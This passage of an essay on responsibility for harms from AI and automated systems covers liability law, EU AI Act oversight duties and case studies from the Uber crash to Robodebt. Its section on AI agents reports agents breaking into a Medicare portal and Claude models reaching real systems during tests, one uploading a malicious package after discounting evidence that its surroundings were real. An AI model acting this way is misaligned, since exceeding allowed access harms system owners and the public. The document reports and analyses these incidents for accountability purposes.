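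The opposing argument is that developers pay for the harm their systems do but are not paid for all the harm they prevent. Suppose physicians working alone cause harm worth 8 per hundred patients by missing clots, and harm worth 3 when they use the model. Patients are better off by 5, but if most of the physicians' mistakes are reasonable, hardly anyone pays for the 8, while the developer may have to pay for all of the 3 and will raise its price to match. A hospital that compares only its own costs could then reject the model.

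Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo (2022) studied American suppliers of materials for medical implants, whose risk of being sued rose suddenly around 1990. Patenting of new implants fell sharply afterwards, even though the suppliers, not the implant makers, faced the new risk. Companies that build medical tools on another company's AI model could be affected in the same way if its developer decided that health care was too risky.

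Other research suggests that liability can encourage innovation. In 2017 the same two economists found that patenting of medical devices fell when American states limited the damages health care providers had to pay, presumably because providers had less reason to buy safer devices. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found in 1993 that companies with higher liability costs did more research, except where the costs were very high. The EU expects its directive to encourage the use of AI by giving businesses more legal certainty. None of the studies concerns AI, but they suggest that the size of the liability matters more than whether it depends on fault.

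### Duties to oversee AI systems

Liability rules take effect after an injury, but the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risks, also sets duties for companies before one occurs. *Article 14* of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias.

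Organisations that use these systems have their own duties under the European Commission's text of *Article 26*. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. For many decisions about individuals, such as hiring, they must tell the person that they are using AI.

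None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and welfare benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including many medical devices. High-risk systems already in use by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

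One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026. This supports Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's objection that nobody can yet assume a settled standard of reasonable care for AI.

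The duties address some of the problems that make human review unreliable, but neither article sets a minimum time for each case. A company could appoint a trained reviewer with full authority to override the system and then send that reviewer sixty decisions an hour. A regulator might reply that "necessary support" includes enough time, but the company would have a reasonable argument that it had complied. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard, since wrong advice misled even physicians trained in AI.

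A breach of these rules does not by itself entitle an injured person to compensation, but it can help them win a claim. Once the duties apply, a court that finds that a product breached mandatory safety rules, for example by not keeping the logs the law requires, will have to presume that the product was defective. But the hospital may be free to delete its logs after six months, even though the patient has three years to bring a claim after learning of the injury, the defect and the company responsible.

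### Treating people and algorithms as one actor

All the liability rules so far assign responsibility to an individual person or company. Beckers and Teubner (2023), in *Human-Algorithm-Hybrids as (Quasi-)Organisations*, argue that this fails when human and algorithmic actions are too closely intertwined to separate. They explore whether the law could treat some associations of humans and algorithms as collective actors, somewhat as it treats companies.

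A court would then not have to decide whether the patient's injury came from the model's ranking or the physician's acceptance. It would find that the hospital's loop as a whole had made a bad decision. Beckers and Teubner ask whether accountability should then be centralised or distributed. A centralised version might require the loop to have its own insurance policy, which the developer and the hospital would pay for. In a distributed version, the members might pay fixed shares, such as 60 and 40 percent.

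This keeps attributability for the group but not for individuals. Joint and several liability already has much the same effect, but the patient must first establish a separate ground for suing each defendant. Collective liability would help most when two sound products interact badly and nobody was careless. Even then, the EU directive may offer a remedy, because a court must consider the foreseeable effects of other products when deciding whether a product is defective.

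The proposal has drawbacks. Someone has to decide who belongs to the association, and the managers who connected the loop would have a strong reason to argue that they don't. Fixed shares also weaken each member's incentive to be careful, since a careful member pays as much as a careless one. And if the physician is a member who has to pay, the rule creates a moral crumple zone. It would be safer to limit payment to the developer and the hospital, which profit from the system and can insure it.

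### Suing the AI system

Another proposal would make the AI system itself a legal person that people could sue. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI agent that earns enough money to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, there may be nobody to sue. Its code may also come from volunteers around the world, which makes it hard to blame any one of them.

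Leibo and colleagues model AI personhood on maritime law. A court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for the damage it caused, even if the owner is abroad or hides behind a chain of companies. The ship doesn't have to be conscious. Leibo and colleagues regard personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately, so an AI agent could be sued without having the right to vote. A court could seize the agent's money or halt its software. For this to work, the agent would need a stable identity, for example through registration with an authority.

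Critics such as Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued in 2017 that people could use artificial legal persons to avoid their own liability. Suppose the developer turns its diagnostic model into a legal person with assets of 20. If the patient can sue only the model, 80 of the 100 in damages goes unpaid, and the developer loses only the 20. The US states of Idaho and Utah have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI.

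The objection is decisive against personhood that replaces the owner's liability, but not against personhood that adds to it. Arresting a ship does not by itself release an owner who can be found from liability. If the patient could collect 20 from the model and 80 from the developer, personhood would do no harm but would add little, because the developer could have paid all 100. Personhood is mainly useful for agents without a traceable owner.

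Even there, the comparison with ships is imperfect, because many copies of an agent can run in different countries at once, and an agent that can earn money can presumably also move that money. A legislature could instead forbid anyone to host an agent without a registered owner and insurance. That would give victims someone to sue without making the agent a person, though enforcement would also depend on finding the computers that run the agent.

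### Compensation without blame

All of these rules can give an injured person money without establishing that anyone did wrong. When the developer pays the patient 100 under strict liability, the patient is fully compensated, but the court finds only that the model was not safe enough. The patient may not get an explanation either. The EU directive lets patients demand relevant evidence in court, but judges can keep trade secrets confidential, and a company that settles early may never have to disclose anything.

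Criminal law mostly still requires fault. Britain's rules for self-driving cars treat punishment and compensation separately. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a person who sits at the controls while an authorised car drives itself is a "user-in-charge" and generally commits no offence through how the car drives. The law therefore protects the person who would otherwise be easiest to blame, which is the reverse of a moral crumple zone.

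If the car issues a demand to take over, a user who has not done so by the end of the warning period loses the protection and is again liable as an ordinary driver. The rules must ensure that this period is long enough for the user to take control, and that the car deals safely with a user's failure to respond. Users also lose the protection if they deliberately tamper with the car to make it drive itself where it is not authorised to. A user who relies on the protection in court has to prove that the car was driving itself and that no warning period had run out, so the outcome could depend on the car's records.

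For each authorised car, the UK Parliament also requires a named company, the "authorised self-driving entity", which has general responsibility for ensuring that the car keeps driving safely and legally. The company must have a good reputation and enough money. If the car commits a traffic infraction, the government can suspend or withdraw its authorisation. Most of the Act was not in force when Parliament passed it in May 2024, and the government later said it aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

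The Act creates new crimes that depend on what people knew or should have known. A user-in-charge commits an offence by using a car in a dangerous state only if the danger would have been obvious to a careful user when the self-driving feature was switched on. It is also an offence to use a car with nobody at the controls and no licensed company overseeing the journey, and the maximum sentence is life imprisonment if someone dies. But a person has a defence if they did not know this and could not reasonably have known it.

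Suppose a well-maintained car in self-driving mode kills a pedestrian, although the company tested it properly and the user had no warning. The insurer compensates the family, and the government may take the car off the road, but nobody has committed a crime. The family may still want someone punished, and Danaher's retribution gap remains.

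## How responsibility was assigned in actual cases

Legal rules determine whom a victim can sue and whom a prosecutor can charge, but someone still has to bring the case, and a court or inquiry must decide it. The seven cases below run from a fatal car crash in 2018 to AI agents that broke into computer systems in 2026.

### The safety driver in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to supervise the car and take over if necessary, sat alone at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, investigated the crash and published the fullest account of it, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

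The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. With each change it treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted her path. It also made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second in such an emergency, in case of a false alarm, and then to brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash, which it no longer could. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, because the two radar systems might have interfered with each other.

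Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for nearly a third of the trip, including about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the crash. Vasquez is an imperfect example of a moral crumple zone because she had real control and gave it up.

Uber knew more than Vasquez about what could go wrong. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and it trained its operators to expect jaywalkers. Researchers had known for decades that people are bad at watching a machine that seldom fails. Five months before the crash, Uber nevertheless cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had cameras pointing at the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Its head of operations was also its safety manager, with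 no experience in safety management. Arizona did not require companies to submit a safety plan before testing such cars.

The NTSB named the distraction of the car's operator, Vasquez, as the probable cause of the crash that killed Herzberg. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and failure to deal with their complacency; Arizona's lax oversight; and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs. But the NTSB does not assign blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

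Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County because Maricopa had once taken part in a safety campaign with Uber. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. The office did not explain its reasons, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). If she completes it, the offence could become a misdemeanour, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal.

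Uber settled with Herzberg's family, so no civil court judged its conduct either. The decision not to prosecute may have been legally correct, since it is difficult to prove that a company committed a crime, but the prosecutor's office gave no reasons, so nobody outside it can check. Uber's later changes are evidence of how much it could have changed before the crash. It restored the second operator, installed cameras that raise an alert when an operator looks away, and kept the factory-fitted braking switched on. It also changed the frequency of its own radar to stop it and the car's factory-fitted radar from interfering with each other.

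### A jury divides the fault

A similar crash in Florida had a very different legal outcome. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

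Many of the facts were undisputed, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). McGee accepted that it was his job to watch for stop signs and that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash. He had also pressed the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's limit of 45 mph on that road. The car detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the parked Chevrolet, but it did not sound a warning or brake. The two sides disputed whether pressing the accelerator had disabled automatic emergency braking.

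Tesla had good reason to know that McGee was misusing the system. In the three months he had owned the car, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention. He would often pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and resume using Autopilot. On the day of the crash, he had already been locked out once and was one warning away from another lockout. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot. In its manual, Tesla told drivers to use automatic steering only on highways and limited-access roads, but its software let them use it on roads like this one.

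Causation was a weak point in the evidence against Tesla. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have looked for his phone and crashed in a car without Autopilot, but they argued that Autopilot had made him complacent. McGee said he had thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle.

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. *Tesla Appeals $243 Million Autopilot Crash Verdict* (Tesla North, 2025) reports that the jury set compensatory damages at $129 million and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Tesla therefore owed about $243 million, made up of the punitive damages and $42.6 million for its third of the compensation. Of that $42.6 million, $19.5 million was for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, as CBT News reported. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, so the 67% finding reduced what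 Tesla owed but did not determine what he paid.

Tesla had a third of the fault but owed about three-quarters of the $329 million in damages. Punitive damages don't have to match the percentages of fault, because they are meant to punish a company and deter others, while the percentages divide responsibility for the injuries.

Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer (Fortune, 2025). In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed. *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026) argues that the company did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the appeal court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation (Electrek,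 *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also supports Tesla, lists the appeal as pending.

The verdict satisfies completeness because the shares add up to 100%. But it violates the foreseeability bound, which would give McGee and Tesla tiny shares because a crash was unlikely on any one drive. The jury instead considered how badly each had behaved given the kind of harm they could expect, as juries in negligence cases usually do.

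The type of proceeding probably explains much of the difference in outcome between the two crashes. In both, a driver was looking for or at a phone, and a company had the means to know that drivers were not paying attention. A civil jury can split fault between parties, for example two-thirds and one-third, while a criminal court must convict or acquit each defendant and can judge only those the prosecutor charges. Who the victims were also matters. In an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the jury cleared Tesla where the driver had been drinking, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Benavides Leon and Angulo had done nothing wrong and had never agreed to rely on Autopilot.

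### Robodebt

The Australian government's Robodebt scheme used a fixed rule and no machine learning. Australia pays welfare benefits according to what a person earns each fortnight. From 2015, the scheme took the annual income that employers had reported to the tax office, spread it evenly over the year, and compared the result with what people had told the welfare agency. People who could not explain a discrepancy received a bill.

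Australia's Robodebt scheme spread a person's annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. If someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and claimed benefits in the second half, the scheme assigned them A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which they earned nothing. Even if they had correctly reported no income while on benefits, the government treated them as having claimed dishonestly or by mistake. It demanded about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people in this way. The government ended the scheme in 2020, after the Federal Court had found it unlawful, according to the *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

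Matthias's argument about learning machines does not apply here, because anyone who understood the rule could predict how it would affect people with irregular incomes. The foreseeability bound would also hardly limit responsibility, since false debts were close to certain. The people who received the bills were in the worst position to correct them, as they often had to find payslips several years old to disprove a calculation that the government had never checked.

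A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, investigated who was responsible. It heard 115 witnesses and received more than 958,000 documents from the government, according to its *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. It concluded in July 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

The commission also made findings about individuals. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way might be unlawful. The commission found that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, had allowed the cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why that warning had disappeared from the proposal. Morrison rejects this finding. The commission also found that Kathryn Campbell, who ran the department responsible for the scheme, did nothing of substance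 when she learned of information showing that the scheme was illegal.

The commissioner could recommend prosecutions but could not punish anyone. According to The New Daily's *‘Gross betrayal’: Civil and criminal prosecutions in Robodebt fallout* (2023), a sealed chapter referred individuals to the federal police, the anti-corruption commission, the public service commission and a law society. Keeping the names secret protected any future trial, but the public did not know who had to answer for which actions.

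The referrals moved slowly. In 2024 the public service commission found that twelve current and former officials had broken the code of conduct 97 times, but it could not penalise those who had already left. The anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate the people referred to it. It reversed that decision in February 2025, after its inspector criticised how its head had handled a conflict of interest.

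The government had already refunded the money and paid compensation under a class action settlement, without admitting liability. The victims therefore got money years before anyone established which officials were to blame. Many officials contributed to Robodebt, but the documents were good enough for the commission to separate their roles.

### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. In fact, Air Canada did not accept claims after travel. The reply linked to a page with the correct policy, which Moffatt did not open, according to the law firm Lerners.

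In Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Moffatt claimed $880 from the airline. Law360 reported that Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal member in British Columbia rejected this argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and found that Moffatt did not have to check one part of the website against another. The lawyer Kirsten Thompson explains in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (2024) that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care that its chatbot was accurate, and had to pay $650.88 in damages.

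Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, but the tribunal could hold the airline fully responsible to Moffatt without knowing why the chatbot gave the wrong answer or which supplier had built it. Air Canada had chosen to put the chatbot on its website, could have tested it against its own policy, and was the only party Moffatt had dealt with. If a supplier was also at fault, Air Canada could pursue that separately.

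The case was unusually simple because Moffatt had the text of the conversation, the loss was an exact sum, and only one company could plausibly owe it. The decision does not bind other courts, but it rejects the idea that a company can escape responsibility by treating its software as a separate party.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Reports differ on the number, and Iranian state media put it at 182.

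Some of the main facts are no longer seriously disputed. American investigators had concluded by early March that the United States fired on the school, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026), although President Trump had blamed Iran. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside its perimeter. Amnesty International found from satellite images that a wall had separated the two since some time between 2013 and 2016, and Air Force Times reported that the school had its own website. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main one, according to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation.

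The role of AI is much less clear. American forces chose targets with the help of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources. Anthropic's model Claude was part of the system. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that Maven lets staff plan strikes in minutes instead of hours or days. Semafor's sources blamed people for the error. Officials quoted in the Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, reprinted from the New York Times, also thought new technology was an unlikely cause.

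By September the accounts had changed. An unreleased Pentagon review blamed the strike on old intelligence, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI, according to Erfan's newsletter article *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), drawing on American reports, adds that some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about a target. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence.

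These accounts can all be true. People could have relied on Maven for a check it did not perform, even if it did not malfunction. If so, the staff thought the software was checking the data, while its maker thought the staff were. Somebody at the Pentagon should have decided before the war whose job it was.

Human approval would not have helped much here. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision, though he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this strike. But Semafor points out that a reviewer who saw only the old information had little reason to doubt that the site was military. The people who could have stopped the strike did not know about the school, and the analyst who did had no power to intervene. Romanchuk and Bondar would call this a responsibility vacuum. That is a better excuse for the person who gave the final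 approval than for the organisation, which could have compared recent photographs with old ones. It is still unclear whether anyone asked for such a comparison.

No one has publicly taken responsibility. Investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. An official explained the later delay by saying that the failures went back years and involved many layers. In May the head of Central Command told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek.

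A long investigation is reasonable when many people were involved, but their number is a poor reason to withhold the result. The United States could acknowledge that it fired the missiles without first deciding how much blame each officer deserves. Congress can act as a forum in Bovens's sense only if someone gives it an account to judge.

### AI agents that entered real systems

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It reached public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). OpenAI did not tell the government until September. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,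 about the late disclosure. The agent may have compromised three other government systems.

Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The breach is the kind of event Matthias had in mind, in which a machine does something its makers may not have predicted. But people decided when to tell the Australian government, and for about three months officials could not look for damage because they did not know about the breach. OpenAI can therefore be at fault for the delay whether or not it was responsible for what the agent did. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that emails and text messages later revealed delays and worries within the Australian government as well. The same magazine reported that by November the government was planning stricter rules for AI companies.

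Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September 2026 in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic's September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

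Words like "recklessly" can suggest that the models are to blame. They are useful as descriptions of behaviour because they help engineers see what to correct, but a model cannot compensate anyone or explain itself to a court. The people who set up and supervised the tests were the ones who could have prevented the incidents. They had a duty to check that a system being tested for its ability to break into computers could not reach real ones. They did not need to predict what it would do with an internet connection to know this.

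Anthropic published its assessment, giving outsiders an account of what had happened and accepting that its models had behaved badly. OpenAI also published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, according to Fortune. These reports are valuable, but the companies chose what to investigate and wrote the conclusions. Accountability in Bovens's sense would also require an outside forum.

### Comparing the cases

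The table compares the cases by the three requirements. The foreseeability column records whether someone could have expected this kind of harm.

| Case | Attributability: who contributed | Foreseeability: who could expect such harm | Completeness: who answered for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | Operator, Uber, pedestrian, Arizona | Uber, and to a lesser extent the operator | The operator in court; Uber only through a settlement |
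| Benavides v. Tesla | Driver and Tesla | Both | Both, in shares that add up to 100%; appeal pending |
| Robodebt | Ministers and officials | Those who knew the rule and the legal advice | The state paid; individuals answered late and in part |
| Air Canada | Air Canada, perhaps a supplier | Air Canada | Air Canada |
| Minab | US military; individual roles unpublished | Planners, from available images | Nobody in public |
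| Medicare portal | OpenAI and its agent | OpenAI, at least in general terms | OpenAI faced public criticism |
| Anthropic's tests | The models and whoever set up the tests | The people who ran the tests | Anthropic, in its own report |

Missing knowledge was seldom the main obstacle to assigning responsibility. In every case, somebody had the information to expect this kind of harm or could easily have obtained it, but that person was often not the one who took the last step before the harm. Uber understood better than Vasquez that operators lose concentration, and the analyst in 2019 knew more about the school than the people who approved the strike. These seven cases therefore offer little evidence of a true responsibility gap, in which everyone takes reasonable care and something terrible happens anyway. This conclusion needs some caution, since almost any accident looks foreseeable in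 hindsight. But Uber's removal of the second operator, Tesla's 23 lockouts and the Australian lawyers' warning all came before the harm.

Records were also better than the literature on opaque algorithms suggests. Uber's cameras recorded where Vasquez was looking, and Tesla's logs recorded every lockout. The more common problem was that the right people did not see the records in time. Uber's supervisors rarely watched the recordings, the note about the school was in a separate system, and Australia learned of the Medicare breach three months late. Solozobov's proposal for a complete record of each decision would have solved these problems only if someone had also been required to read the records.

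Missing legal duties mattered most in Tempe, where Arizona let Uber test its cars without a safety plan. The NTSB recommended that the state require one and that federal regulators make companies submit safety assessments, which were then voluntary. New duties may also matter for AI agents, especially a duty to tell victims promptly. New duties would have made less difference to Robodebt, which was already illegal and continued for years because officials who had reason to doubt its legality did not act.

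The remaining explanation, unwillingness to enforce existing duties, fits Minab and parts of Robodebt best. The Pentagon has investigators, evidence and the authority to discipline its staff, but has told the public almost nothing. Unwillingness may also explain the decision not to charge Uber, but no one can judge that without the prosecutor's reasons. The families in Minab have no forum comparable to the one in the Air Canada case, where a customer could start the process alone, at little cost, before a tribunal that had to give a decision.

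These seven prominent cases are not a representative sample, and they probably make responsibility look easier to trace than it usually is. A death or a national scandal leads to an inquiry with the power to demand documents, but a job applicant wrongly rejected by an algorithm may never learn that one was used. If nobody can work out what caused a harm, there is usually no trial to report. Settlements hide other cases, and Fortune notes that many similar lawsuits against Tesla were dismissed or settled before any jury could divide the fault. The public knows about most of the incidents with AI agents only because the companies disclosed them, so it cannot tell how many others the companies missed or withheld.
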